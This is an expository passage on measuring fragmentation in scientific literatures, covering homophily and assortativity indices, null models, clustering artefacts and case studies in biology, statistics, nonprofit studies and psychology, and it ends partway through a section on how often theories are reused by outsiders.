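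A measure that James Coleman proposed in 1958 takes the expected value into account. It is computed for each group separately, as the internal share minus the expected share, divided by the largest value that difference could have:

$$\text{Coleman index} = \frac{\text{internal share} - \text{expected share}}{1 - \text{expected share}}$$

*Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (2012) applies it to citations among papers in ten subject classes. In class 70, 49% of citations went to papers of the same class, and in class 50, 43% did, so the two look similar. But class 70 contained 32% of all the papers and class 50 only 2%. The Coleman index is 0.26 for class 70 and 0.42 for class 50. Class 10 sent 10% of its citations to itself, contained 10% of the papers, and scored 0. (These figures cover only the citations that the paper's model treats as random.)

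Newman's assortativity coefficient does the same for a whole network. It has the same form as the Coleman index, but the internal share covers the links of all groups. The expected share is the sum, over all groups, of the share of links that begin in a group times the share that end there. The example gives (0.71 − 0.51)/(1 − 0.51) = 0.42. A value of 0 means chance mixing, and 1 means that every link is internal. The minimum depends on the groups. With four equal groups it is −0.33, because random links would already mostly join nodes from different groups. In Newman's own cases, sexual partnerships in San Francisco in 1992 scored 0.62 by race, and the 2000 schedule of American college football games scored 0.59 by conference, the league in which a team plays much of its season.

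### Preference is different from isolation

The assortativity coefficient can understate the preference for links within groups when one group is much smaller than the other. Karimi and Oliveira (2022), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, built random networks in which two nodes of the same group were four times as likely to share a link as two nodes of different groups. With groups of equal size, the coefficient was 0.6. As one group shrank, the coefficient fell towards 0, although the preference had not changed. Their formula gives 0.16 when the smaller group has 5% of the nodes.

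A proposed adjusted coefficient first divides the share of links between each pair of groups by the product of the groups' sizes. It stays at 0.6 however small the minority is. Among collaborating computer scientists, unadjusted assortativity by gender rose from about 0.05 in 1980 to 0.10 in 2010, which looks like growing separation. The adjusted value stayed at around 0.15, and the change was in the share of women, which rose from 11% to 21%. Anyone who tracks a young, fast-growing research community could likewise mistake a change in its relative size for a change in its isolation.

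The adjusted coefficient measures preference, but a group can prefer its own members without being isolated. In the network with a 5% minority, members of the small group prefer each other four to one, yet 83% of their links go to the large group because it has so many more members. For the large group, 99% of links are internal. The small group is therefore in constant contact with the large one, while most members of the large group have no contact with the small one. The adjusted coefficient is useful for studying whether researchers avoid each other, but studying whether results get from one group to the other requires the unadjusted shares of links for each group separately.

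Separate figures are also needed because opposite tendencies can cancel out. Karimi and Oliveira give a case in which the minority strongly prefers its own members and the majority strongly prefers outsiders, yet both the ordinary and the adjusted coefficient are 0, as with random mixing.

Some indices also take account of a node's neighbours. *The structure of segregation in co-authorship networks* (2022) uses one in which a researcher is more segregated if their co-authors are segregated too. Any community with no outside links scores 1, the maximum, so three people who publish only with one another score the same as an isolated community of hundreds.

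### Dependence on a few bridges

Two groups can have a reasonable number of links between them that all depend on one or two nodes. Betweenness centrality measures this dependence as the share of shortest routes between other nodes that pass through a given node. In the example, S is linked only to R, so R lies on the routes from P to S and from Q to S. It does not lie on the direct link from P to Q, so its score is 2/3. The other three works score 0.

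The internal share does not show this. If the link QR were replaced by QS, the links would be PQ 3, PR 1, QS 1 and RS 2. The internal share would still be 71% and the expected share 51%, and the E-I index and assortativity would not change. But the network would now be a ring, so deleting any one work would leave the other three connected.

In a large network, researchers can test for bridge dependence by deleting the nodes with the highest betweenness and recomputing the giant component or the reachability between groups. If deleting the top 1% separates the groups and deleting a random 1% does not, the connection depends on a few nodes. A study of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers found this kind of dependence.

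A bridge means different things in different networks. In a co-authorship network, it is a person who has worked with both sides. In a co-citation network, it may be a paper on a standard laboratory method, as in Small and Griffith's early map. Such a paper can have very high betweenness even if no finding has passed from one group to the other through it.

### Two meanings of "chance"

An expected value comes from a null model, a randomised version of the network. Hobson, Silk and colleagues (2020), in *A guide to choosing and implementing reference models for social network analysis*, prefer the term "reference model" because a useful one randomises only some features of the data. They give the example of burbils, invented animals with red or orange noses. One research team asks whether burbils associate by nose colour. It keeps the record of which animals associate, shuffles the colours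 9,999 times, and finds that the real assortativity is above the range that covers 95% of the shuffled values. Another team asks whether burbils associate "at random" and compares how unevenly associations are spread in the real network and in randomly generated ones. It finds nothing unusual and cannot say what the result means.

Shuffling group labels tests whether links follow a particular grouping by keeping every link and reassigning the nodes to groups at random. Four works can be divided into two pairs in three ways. The real split, {P,Q} and {R,S}, has an internal share of 71%, and the other two splits have 14% each, for an average of 33%. A random shuffle would produce the real split one time in three, so a network this small cannot provide strong evidence.

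Rewiring keeps each node's number of links and changes where they go. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues, 2016) describes using it to test whether a network's property is meaningful or a common consequence of how many links each node has. The 51% in the example comes from the standard formula for rewiring, which allows a link to join a work to itself. Without such links, the average over rewired versions of this small network is 33%. In a network of thousands of papers, such links are so rare that the difference is negligible.

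The two null models can give opposite answers. Suppose a group has 10% of a field's papers but half of all link ends, because its papers are heavily cited, and 70% of all links stay inside a group. Shuffling the labels gives an expected within-group share of about 82% (0.9² + 0.1²), so the field looks more mixed than chance. Rewiring gives 50% (0.5² + 0.5²), so it looks more divided than chance. Rewiring is the better test here of whether papers favour their own side, because shuffling does not separate the group's popularity from its choice of partners.

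Shuffling is a fair test if the labels come from an independent source, such as the papers' abstracts or their authors' departments. It is nearly worthless for clusters that an algorithm found in the same citations, because the algorithm is designed to find groups with many internal links. The right comparison for those is with the clusters that the same algorithm finds after the links are randomly rewired. When Chen and Redner did this for physics, the rewired network still yielded clusters with a modularity of about 0.2.

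Both null models are easy to reject, because nobody expects cancer researchers to cite papers regardless of subject. A result far above chance therefore confirms that the groups are real but does not show that their separation is unusual or harmful. To show that, the researcher needs to measure a second field in the same way for comparison.

### Agent-based modelling in biology

An agent-based model simulates many individual agents, such as cells, animals or people, that follow rules and interact. Ecologists, epidemiologists and cancer researchers all use such models, with largely the same mathematics. Pugh, Crossley and Hamis (2026), in *Limited knowledge exchange across biological subfields in agent-based modelling*, asked whether these groups learn from each other. They collected 22,936 articles from the Web of Science that mention agent-based or individual-based models, and used a language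 model to sort them by abstract. It classed 7,285 as biology and divided those into ecology, epidemiology, oncology and a remainder. The researchers then counted citations among the 7,285 and shuffled the subfield labels 1,000 times among articles of the same year.

| Subfield | Articles | Citations to own subfield | Range with shuffled labels | E-I index | Coleman index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
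| Ecology | 3,654 | 83% | 58–65% | −0.66 | 0.56 |
| Epidemiology | 1,309 | 81% | 12–16% | −0.62 | 0.78 |
| Oncology | 347 | 69% | 2–5% | −0.38 | 0.68 |
| Other biology | 1,975 | 63% | 23–29% | −0.26 | 0.50 |

The last two columns are calculated from the reported figures, with the middle of the shuffled range as the expected share. After this correction, epidemiology is the most closed of the three named subfields and ecology the least, although ecology looks the most closed of the four by raw share. Ecologists wrote over 80% of these papers each year before 2000, so much of the older literature available to cite is ecology. Oncology papers cite other oncology papers about 18 times as often as chance would predict, although the subfield looks fairly open by the E-I index.

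Authorship was similarly divided. Of 2,195 people with at least two articles in the three named subfields since 2010, 91% had published in only one. This share depends on how subfields are grouped. Among oncology authors, 28% had also published in ecology or epidemiology, but 66% had published in some other subfield when the remainder category counted as one. Even this share was far below the shuffled range. Ecologists also mainly write "individual-based model" while the others mainly write "agent-based model", which makes each literature harder for the other to find.

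The evidence that these subfields mostly cite themselves is strong. Sorting errors probably make the measured separation too small, because when an ecology article is filed under another subfield, its citations to ecology are counted as citations between subfields. The inference from citations to "knowledge exchange" is weaker, because the count left out citations to the 15,651 articles classed as outside biology. Two subfields that learned a technique from the same computing paper would therefore show no connection. Pugh and colleagues also acknowledge that random labels are a minimal baseline and that, without a comparison field, they cannot tell whether the separation is unusually strong. They suggest measuring biological models based on differential equations in the same way.

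Comparing two fields would require groups of similar breadth in both, because narrower groups have fewer internal links. The clustering methods that Šubelj and colleagues compared gave very different shares of internal links for the same papers.

### Statistics

In August 2026, the *StatCite* paper concluded that the major areas of statistics are "closely connected rather than isolated", based on a diagram of citations among nine communities, such as high-dimensional statistics, Bayesian computation and causal inference. The diagram covers a dense core of 25,324 papers (13% of the corpus), each with at least 13 citation links to others in the core. It leaves out the sparsely linked papers, where isolated work would be.

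The statistics study used no null model or comparison field, but it reported a modularity of 0.433 for its nine communities. If each community's share of the links is close to its share of the papers, about 17% of citations would stay inside a community by chance, and adding the modularity implies that about 61% actually do. The assortativity is then roughly 0.5, which is close to the Coleman index for ecology in the agent-based modelling study but below the one for epidemiology. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the statistics communities were derived from citations and the biological labels from abstracts. Still, the difference between "closely connected" and "limited knowledge exchange" partly reflects what the researchers chose to emphasise.

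Measured isolation also depends on the unit of analysis. The corpus covers 62 journals, so there are 3,844 possible links from one journal to another or to itself, and 3,700 of them exist. Almost every statistics journal cites almost every other, so there are hardly any gaps at the journal level.

### Philanthropic and nonprofit studies

Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about research on charities, volunteering and social movements. They collected 60,917 Web of Science articles from 19 specialist journals and a search for 169 keywords, and used the Leiden algorithm to find 20 clusters. To measure the connection between two clusters, they divided the number of links between them by the number inside them. They also drew a map showing only the ties between clusters that are unlikely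 to be noise.

They describe a field with three weakly connected "power centers". Two are single large clusters, on nonprofit organisations (6,779 articles) and social movements (6,098). The third, voluntary action, is a group of smaller clusters on charitable giving and experiments on cooperation. The field's history supports part of this picture. Research on nonprofits and research on voluntary action had separate institutions until the late 1980s, when the main scholarly association changed its name to cover both. Its founders had counted social movements as voluntary action, but that literature has since developed separately.

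The weak ties between clusters are less informative than they look, because the Leiden algorithm draws boundaries where links are sparse. The filter identifies ties stronger than noise, but it does not test whether the missing ties are weaker than expected by chance. Two small clusters, one on self-help groups and one on the governance of shared resources such as fisheries, each have a single tie to the rest of the map, but the researchers suspect that their keywords missed much of the related literature.

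They had no comparison field, but one of their figures can be roughly compared with those from other corpora. Of their articles, 71% cite or are cited by another article in the corpus. The figure is 83% for *StatCite* and about the same for Šubelj and colleagues' scientometrics corpus. Nonprofit research is therefore somewhat more scattered by this measure. The difference may come from how the articles were selected, since the other two corpora contain only chosen journals, while the keyword search found articles in more than 9,000 journals.

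### Psychology

Zagaria and Lombardi (2024), in *A new perspective on trends in psychology*, used search terms rather than citations to measure the isolation of four schools of thought: neuroscience, cognitivism, behaviourism and psychoanalysis. They chose ten terms for each school, such as "cognit*" or "freud*", and counted matching papers in the PsycINFO database every three years from 1979, ending in 2020. They did this for all peer-reviewed journals, for the four journals with the highest impact factor, and for papers not in English. They concluded that the schools showed "strong insularity" because few papers matched two schools at once. Most overlaps were around 1% or less, and the only large one was between cognitivism and neuroscience.

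They did not calculate how much overlap to expect, but their percentages allow a rough estimate. In 1979, behaviourism and neuroscience each matched about 10% of papers in the full set of journals. If the two sets of terms were unrelated, 1% of papers would match both, and about 1% did. In 2020, cognitivism and neuroscience each matched about 20%, so the expected overlap was 4%, and the actual overlap was slightly more than 5%. In the four high-impact journals that year, the expected overlap was about 10% and the actual overlap was almost 15%. So these schools appear together about as often as chance predicts, or more often. The overlaps are small mainly because each school accounts for a small share of psychology.

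Chance is a debatable baseline here too, since schools that study the same minds might be expected to appear together in papers more often than unrelated topics do. The study measures whether single papers use the vocabulary of two schools, which is closer to subject separation than to citation separation. A behaviourist could cite cognitive psychologists throughout a career without writing a paper that matches both lists of terms.

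## When is a measured split produced by the method?

A field can look split because of the method used to measure it. The result depends on which references the database recorded, which papers the corpus includes and the clustering algorithm's settings. Some errors hide real splits instead, so the direction of each error matters.

### Missing references

When a database omits a reference, the citation network lacks that link. Clustering algorithms treat a missing citation the same as one that was never made, so papers that have lost most of their references can end up in small clusters of their own.

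Vu, Buchholz and colleagues (2026), in *Reconnecting Fragmented Citation Networks with Semantic Augmentation*, clustered 662,369 Web of Science papers from 2000 to 2024 in mathematics and operations research (the mathematics of planning and logistics). The Leiden algorithm returned 33 clusters. Two matched the two disciplines and held 99.9% of the papers. The other 31 held 854 papers in total, and the largest had 148.

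The papers in those 31 clusters had lost most of their references, which may be why the clusters look like isolated specialties. Only 2,665 of their 15,559 references (17%) were links in the network. About a third of all the references went to works that the Web of Science does not cover, and half went to works from outside the chosen years, so the choice of period removed more links than the gaps in the database did. The papers kept about 3 references each, compared with an average of 6 across the whole network.

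To repair the network, Vu and colleagues computed an embedding of each paper's title and abstract, then linked each of the 854 papers to the papers with the most similar text. Linking each paper to 10 neighbours reduced the number of clusters from 33 to 9. With 100 neighbours the number fell to 6, and with 1,000 only the two disciplines remained, about as distinct as before.

The result with 1,000 neighbours is weak evidence, because it would probably have happened to any small cluster. No small cluster had more than 148 papers, so at least 85% of a paper's 1,000 new links had to lead out of its own cluster. Text similarity also cannot show that a citation is missing, since two groups can study the same subject without citing each other. The count of lost references is more convincing, but lost references affected only the edges of this map, and the division between the two disciplines remained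 after every repair.

Missing references can distort the main division when a database omits some kinds of references more than others. Suppose a group's papers contain 100 references, of which 60 go to the group's own articles, 20 to another group's journal articles and 20 to that other group's forum posts. A database without forum posts keeps only 80 of these references, which raises the share going to the group's own articles from 60% to 75%.

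Real databases miss more references in some parts of the literature than in others. Of the Chinese journal articles that *Beyond openness* (2025) examined in OpenAlex, only 7% had any references recorded. Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, whose work on clustering is discussed below, cite evidence that OpenAlex is also more likely to lack references for work from lower-impact journals and less prestigious institutions. *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018) reports that in the humanities, the social sciences and business, more than half of all citations appeared only in Google Scholar. Depending on the area, 48% to 65% of the citations unique to Google Scholar came from theses, books, conference papers, preprints and other documents outside journals.

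Duplicate records remove links too. Borrego and Urbano found a *Nature* article with two records in OpenAlex, one with 66,550 citations and the other with 3,729. If two papers cite the same article but OpenAlex files their citations under different records, the two papers do not appear to share that reference. This is a risk in any field where people cite both the preprint and the published version. Databases can also contain false links. Borrego and Urbano describe a check of three journals from one publisher, in which at least 9% of the references registered with Crossref did not appear in the articles.

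The simplest check is to count how many references the database matched in each group. If one group has lost far more references than the other, researchers can add the missing documents by hand or repeat the analysis with a second database.

### The choice of papers

The rule that selects the corpus can remove the papers that connect two groups. Suppose psychologists write four papers about loneliness, sociologists write four about social isolation, and gerontologists write four about living alone. The loneliness papers cite one another 6 times, as do the social isolation papers, but only one citation runs between these two groups. The papers on living alone cite each of the other groups 5 times and one another twice.

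A search for "loneliness" or "social isolation" finds eight papers and 13 citations, 12 of them within a group. The internal share is 92%, and the assortativity, which corrects for chance, is 0.85. If the search also includes "living alone", it finds all twelve papers and 25 citations, 14 of them within a group. The internal share falls to 56% and the assortativity to 0.34 only because the search terms changed.

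Choosing papers by hand can also produce a split. Someone who already believes the field has two schools will probably pick typical papers from each and pass over those that belong to neither. Choosing papers by venue produces a split if the papers connecting the schools appear in journals that are not on the list.

Held and Velden (2019), in *How to interpret algorithmically constructed topical structures of research specialties?*, showed how much the boundary matters in invasion biology, the study of species that spread outside their native range. They found papers by searching for 11 phrases, such as "invasive species", and clustered 25,680 of them using only the citations among them. Sixteen clusters covered over 90% of the papers. In a map of about 20 million publications from all of science, it took 91 clusters to cover a similar share of the same papers. Topics such as marine invasions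 split into clusters about crabs, oysters or jellyfish.

Invasion biology papers are spread over more clusters on the global map than the clusters' smaller size can explain. These clusters average about 5,000 publications, so a self-contained field of 25,680 papers would fill about five. Instead, one third of the papers fell into four clusters, and the rest were scattered over hundreds. Papers on invasive jellyfish apparently have closer ties to other jellyfish research than to papers on invasive plants. Invasion biology looks like one field with 16 topics on a map of papers selected by keyword, and like small parts of many fields on a map of all publications.

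The handling of leftover categories can also affect the measured split. In their study of agent-based models, Pugh and colleagues kept the "other biology" papers in the citation counts because dropping them would have raised each subfield's share of citations to itself. They also estimated that their classifier had wrongly filed about 1,700 biology papers as non-biology, which removed the citations to and from those papers from the counts.

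Statistical corrections cannot restore papers missing from the corpus. Researchers can rebuild the corpus with a different selection rule, or add every paper that cites both groups, and check whether the split remains.

### Small groups that disappear

Maximising the modularity score, as Louvain tries to do, can merge separate groups and so hide splits. In *Resolution limit in community detection*, Fortunato and Barthélemy (2007) worked out when this happens.

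Merging two clusters has two effects on modularity. If e links run between the clusters and the network has m links in total, the share of internal links rises by e/m. The share expected by chance also rises, by d₁d₂/2m², where d₁ and d₂ are the total degrees of the two clusters. Merging therefore raises modularity whenever

$$e > \frac{d_1 d_2}{2m}$$

The right-hand side is the number of links expected between the two clusters by chance. When both clusters are small and the network is large, that number is below 1, so a single link is enough to merge them.

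In a network with m = 50,000 links, two clusters that share one link and have one link each to the rest of the network merge if each has fewer than about √(m/2) = 158 internal links. That is about 40 papers per cluster if papers cite four others in their own cluster on average. So a cluster with fewer than about √(2m) = 316 internal links may really be two or more clusters.

Fortunato and Barthélemy illustrate this with 30 groups of five nodes, where each node is linked to every other node in its group. Single links join the groups in a ring. The obvious division into 30 groups has a modularity of 0.876, but joining neighbouring groups in pairs gives 0.888, so an algorithm that maximises modularity will return 15 clusters. In a real network of gene regulation in yeast, the division with the highest modularity had 9 clusters, and clustering each of them again gave 57 in total.

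The merged clusters also look more isolated than the original groups, because links between the merged groups now count as internal. In the ring, the share of links that are internal rises from 91% to 95%. A map of a large literature can therefore hide the split between a small community and its neighbour while making the combined cluster look more closed.

One remedy is to cluster each cluster again, as Fortunato and Barthélemy did. They warn that this leaves out links to the rest of the network, so researchers still need to check that each part has more internal links than expected by chance. The constant Potts model also avoids the problem.

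### Clusters in networks without groups

Clustering algorithms find clusters even when there are none. Suppose that 10,000 papers form a chain in which each cites only the paper before it. Cutting the chain into 100 stretches of 100 papers gives a modularity of 0.98, although the positions of the cuts are arbitrary. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral (2004), in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that random networks can have high modularity too. Some sets of nodes have extra links among them by chance, and the algorithm searches for those sets.

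The modularity expected by chance tends to be higher when papers have fewer links, so lost references can raise it even when the losses are random. A modularity of 0.4 may be strong evidence of groups in a dense network but no evidence in a sparse one, so it needs to be compared with the modularity of rewired versions of the same network.

Bommarito, Katz and Zelner (2009), in *On the Stability of Community Detection Algorithms on Longitudinal Citation Data*, tested three algorithms on simulated citation networks that grew over time. In the simplest version, about one new paper appeared at each of 200 steps and cited about one earlier paper at random. After every step, they clustered the network again and checked how often two papers from the same cluster stayed together.

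Over 50 simulations, pairs stayed together 95% of the time with the edge-betweenness algorithm, 93% with fast-greedy and 63% with leading eigenvector. Leading eigenvector separated more than a third of pairs after about one new paper arrived. When each new paper cited four papers instead of one, edge-betweenness found an average of 14 clusters, leading eigenvector 7 and fast-greedy 5. The simulations assigned citations at random, so none of these clusters corresponded to a real group.

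### Clusters that change between runs

Louvain visits papers in a random order, so two runs on the same network can give different clusters. *Multiplex coupling* (Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano, 2026) measured this variation in three collections of papers, on management, explainable AI and disinformation. It clustered each collection separately by shared references and by shared keywords, both times linking each paper only to its 10 nearest neighbours.

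They compared clusterings with the adjusted Rand index, which is based on whether two clusterings agree about putting each pair of papers together or apart. The index is 1 if the clusterings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than expected by chance. In the table, the first two rows compare runs that differ only in their random starting point, and the ranges cover the three collections. The other rows cover only the 2,004 management papers and compare the original clustering with one that changed a single choice.

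| What differed | Agreement, clusters by shared references | Agreement, clusters by shared keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Random start, single runs | 0.47–0.76 | 0.43–0.44 |
| Random start, consensus of 20 runs | 0.82–0.94 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Leiden instead of Louvain | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 20 neighbours instead of 10 | 0.74 | 0.39 |
| 5 neighbours instead of 10 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Only the 1,000 most cited papers | 0.44 | 0.35 |

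A consensus clustering combines many runs. It weights each link by the share of runs that put its two papers together, drops links with a weight below one half, and repeats until all runs agree. This made the results much more reproducible, but the settings still affected them. Part of that effect is only a change of scale. With 5 neighbours there were 35 reference clusters instead of 16, and splitting a cluster lowers the index even if the parts make sense.

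Keeping only the most cited papers removed most of the recent ones, which changed the reference clusters a great deal. Maps based on a field's classics may be distorted in the same way.

Aria and colleagues also created 72 artificial collections of papers with known groups. They found 254 groups of papers that appeared to share references but cover several topics, of which 20 were false. The false ones appeared when the algorithm split a single topic in two. They repeated the analysis with 5 and 20 neighbours. Only 5 of the 211 groups that kept their structure at every setting were false, compared with 15 of the other 43. So a split that persists across settings is much more likely to be real than one that doesn't.

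An agreement score is hard to interpret without knowing which clusterings the researchers compared. In *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a map of 692 papers on AI bias, the text clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.53 with tuned settings and 0.36 with default settings. Both numbers compare the clusters with five subject areas that the researchers assigned by hand, so neither measures how well the four tuned clusters agree with the three default ones. The tuned score is also higher partly because the researchers chose those settings for how well they separated the hand-assigned areas.

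How closely two clusterings appear to agree can also depend on the measure used. *A Graph Approach to the Academic Publishing Network* (2026) compares Louvain and Leiden on a co-authorship network of 96,414 people. Louvain found 11,289 communities and Leiden found 11,294, both with a modularity of 0.953. The paper calls the results practically identical and cites a normalised mutual information of 0.964, but that measure tends to be high when there are thousands of tiny clusters. The adjusted Rand index was lower, at 0.764. Clusterings with the same modularity can therefore contain different groups.

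Instability matters most for claims about exact boundaries or the number of groups. Broad divisions are often more stable, as the split between mathematics and operations research was. Researchers can also avoid the problem by defining the groups in advance, for example by department, and using citations only to measure links between them.

### What a citation means

A citation network gives every reference the same weight, whether the cited paper inspired the work, was one of ten listed in the introduction, or was criticized. Since the 1970s, researchers have read the passages around citations to determine what each one is for. *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications* (2017) describes a scheme that Chubin and Moitra published in 1975. The scheme's categories include "basic" citations, where the findings depend on the cited paper, and "perfunctory" ones, which authors make without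 further comment.

An early study described in *Accumulation of Knowledge in Para-Scientific Areas* (2018) classed 41% of citations as perfunctory. In *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias*, Bornmann and Leibel (2025) report estimates of up to 50% for perfunctory citations and up to 40% for persuasive ones, which are meant to strengthen the author's case. Of the 27,052 hand-labelled citations in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, 43% only gave background. *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field* (2016) sorted 1,969 citations from computational linguistics into seven functions, and most of them were background citations. Bornmann and Leibel also report that most studies find errors, such as citing a source that does not support the claim, in 10% to 20% of citations.

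Critical citations are rare. They made up 2.4% of citations in one study of the *Journal of Immunology*, according to *Core Elements in the Process of Citing Publications*. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019) reviews later studies and also finds them rare in most, although one comparison found them most common in philosophy. They therefore probably change little on most maps. They could matter a great deal when two hostile camps often cite each other to criticize, because the camps may then look well connected.

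Defenders of citation maps reply that individual citations are unreliable but the overall pattern is not. Whether this is right depends on whether the unreliability is noise or bias, which Bornmann and Leibel distinguish as random variation in what authors cite and a systematic tendency. Suppose a field has two groups of equal size, half of all citations are perfunctory, and 70% of the rest, which reflect real influence, stay inside a group. If authors scatter the perfunctory citations at random, half of those stay inside a group, and the measured share is 60%. If authors use them only to acknowledge colleagues in their own group, the measured share is 85%.

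So noise makes a split look smaller than it is, and the defenders are right that it cannot create one, but a bias towards one's own group can. The counts above do not show whether noise or this bias is more common, because they sort citations by purpose without recording whether the cited paper came from the author's own group.

Jeong, Marinelli and colleagues (2026), in *The backbone of science*, tested the defence in five fields, including quantum computing and network science. They had a language model pick out the references each paper would not have been possible without, and built new networks from those alone, which kept only 16% to 27% of the citations. The lists from two versions of the prompt overlapped by only 26% to 35% on average among papers with more than a few choices. Yet the networks from both prompts had mostly the same highly cited papers as the full network, and their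 community structure was about equally strong.

The agreement on highly cited papers is weaker evidence than it looks, because these papers remain highly cited even in a network of randomly chosen references. Citation counts from the two prompts correlated at 0.86 to 0.94, but counts from the first prompt's network correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with those from the random network.

The result for community structure is more informative, because randomly chosen references produced weaker communities than the model's choices did. But Jeong and colleagues compared only how strong the communities were, not which papers they contained, and equally strong communities can contain different papers. The defence is therefore plausible for broad patterns but untested for the boundaries between particular groups. Labelling every citation with a language model would not yet resolve this, because *Scaling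 In, Not Up?* (2026) also found that GPT-5's coding of citations depends on the wording of the prompt.

### What to check in a study of fragmentation

The following checks are listed roughly in order of importance, because a mistake in the corpus or the references affects everything after it.

- **Selection.** Look for the exact search terms, journals or reading list, and ask which papers would connect the groups and whether the rule would have found them. A second corpus built by a different rule is a good sign.
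- **References.** The study should give the share of references that the database matched in each group, and the number of papers dropped for having no links.
- **Chance.** A modularity score or an internal share needs the value for a randomised network next to it.
- **Stability.** The split should appear in repeated runs, with at least two algorithms and several settings. If there is an agreement score, check which two clusterings it compares.
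- **Size.** If a small community seems to have merged with a larger one, check whether the researchers clustered the larger one again.
- **Reading.** Someone should have read a sample of the citations between the groups. Twenty citations that use the other group's results mean something different from twenty that mention it in passing.

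## How often are theories used by people other than their originators?

Even when all the papers in a field cite each other, some of its theories may be used only by the people who proposed them, which is the other problem described at the start. Psychologists have an old joke that researchers treat theories like toothbrushes and don't want anyone else's. Testing whether this is true requires counting outside reuse, meaning use of a theory in a publication with no originator (a person who first proposed it) among its authors. Most published counts instead measure how many papers in some collection mention each theory, which is easier. They keep finding that a few theories turn up often and most turn up once. Because these counts don't separate originators from other users, that result is not evidence of the toothbrush problem, though it is easy to mistake for it.

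### Deciding what counts

The strictest definition of a theory is not useful for measuring how many theories go untested. Cucina and McDaniel (2016), in *Pseudotheory proliferation is damaging the organizational sciences*, reserve the word for a hypothesis that has held up in many replications, so the share of untested theories would be zero by definition.

Researchers who count theories use looser definitions. McPhetres, Albayrak-Aydemir and colleagues (2021), in *A decade of theory as reflected in Psychological Science (2009–2019)*, define a theory as a framework for understanding some aspect of the natural world that makes predictions or guides interpretation and is more than a single effect or a conjecture. Davis, Hildon and colleagues (2015), in *Theories of Behaviour and Behaviour Change across the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, require concepts or statements that specify how phenomena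 relate. Roy and Mukhopadhyay (2023), in *Theoretical Backbone of Library and Information Science*, also searched for "framework", "model", "pattern", "paradigm" and "method", because researchers in that field use these words interchangeably with "theory". A looser definition usually includes more items that only one paper mentions.

Researchers also have to decide when to count two theories as one. Davis and colleagues listed 82 theories of behaviour, and a later book added one more. Another team screened these 83 for *An ontology-based modelling system (OBMS) for representing behaviour change theories* and kept 76. Four of the seven it dropped had already become part of a broader theory by the same authors. Davis and colleagues also counted Social Learning Theory (6 articles) separately from Social Cognitive Theory (29 articles), which grew out of it. Merging the two would remove a rarely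 used theory from the list, even though researchers' use of theories had not changed.

A paper can use a theory by naming it, testing a prediction from it, or extending it. Colquitt and Zapata-Phelan (2007), in *Trends in theory building and theory testing*, rated management articles separately on how much they build theory and how much they test it, so one article can do both. Extensions are the hardest use to count because they often get new names. *Theoretical explanations for maintenance of behaviour change* covers 100 theories, 53 of them specifically about health behaviour, and most of those 53 build on existing theories. Counting names would give dozens of new theories there, even though much of the activity is reuse.

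A theory's originators usually wrote its founding paper, but papers that use the theory often don't name them. In Roy and Mukhopadhyay's corpus, 531 of 640 articles (82.9%) did not name the originators. Some theories have no founding paper. John Boyd, a US fighter pilot, developed the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a theory of how to out-think an opponent, and spread it through six-hour briefings with slides. Van der Veer Martens, in *The Impact of Outliers*, found that scholarly citations to it began only in 2000, after some two decades of growing influence in the military. Former students and close collaborators aren't originators under the definition above, but their tests of a theory are less independent than a stranger's.

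### Coding the papers

Text mining is the easiest way to find uses of theories, but its results need checking. Beller and Bender (2017), in *Theory, the Final Frontier?*, searched the titles, keywords and abstracts of 2,046 psychology articles for the string "theor". It appeared in 431, but in 39 of those it referred only to something other than a scientific theory, such as conspiracy theories or "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others are thinking.

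Human coders can tell a test of a theory from a passing mention, but coding takes time and coders sometimes disagree. Another approach is to read the papers that cite the theory's founding publication. Field, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Using the Knowledge to Action Framework in practice*, did this for one framework, using three databases to find the citing papers and checking whether and how they had used it. Because the search starts from the founding publication, the originators are known from the outset. The method misses uses that don't cite that publication, and it collects many citations that are only background.

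A language model could read far more papers than a person, but its labels need the same checks of agreement as a human coder's.

### Ten theories and several headline figures

Suppose a field proposes ten theories, each in its own paper, and someone then tracks every later paper that uses them.

- Nobody ever uses five of the theories again.
- Two theories get three later uses each, all by their originators.
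- Two theories get one later use each, by outsiders.
- One theory gets 20 later uses, all by outsiders.

There are 28 later uses, 22 of them by outsiders. All the figures below are correct descriptions of this field.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Theories that anyone used again | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Theories that outsiders used | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Share of later uses by outsiders | 22 of 28 (79%) |
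| Share of later uses that went to one theory | 20 of 28 (71%) |
| Mean later uses per theory | 2.8 |
| Median later uses per theory | 0.5 |

Outsiders ignored 70% of the field's theories but account for 79% of theory use. Critics of the field could cite the first figure and defenders the second, but the first counts all theories equally, including ones that deserved to be ignored, and the second depends almost entirely on one theory.

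The share of single-use theories, those that appear in only one publication of the corpus, depends on whether the corpus includes the founding papers. If it does, all ten theories appear and five are single-use (50%) because nobody used them again. If it doesn't, only five theories appear and two are single-use (40%), but outsiders did use those two. A single appearance can therefore mean that nobody took up a theory or that an outsider did, and counting names doesn't distinguish the two cases.

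### Theories in *Psychological Science*

McPhetres and colleagues examined all 2,225 articles reporting original data that *Psychological Science* published from 2009 to 2019. The journal is the flagship of the Association for Psychological Science, covers the whole discipline, and lists theoretical significance among its criteria for publication.

They first searched the text for theory-related words. "Theory" appeared in 53.66% of articles, and 1,605 articles contained either "theory" or "theories". Ten trained coders then read the passages around these words and recorded whether the article named a specific theory and whether it explicitly claimed to test a prediction from one.

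| Articles that | Number | Share of all 2,225 | Share of the 1,605 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used "theory" or "theories" | 1,605 | 72% | 100% |
| named a specific theory | 539 | 24.22% | 33.58% |
| claimed to test a prediction from a specific theory | 246 | 11% | 15.33% |

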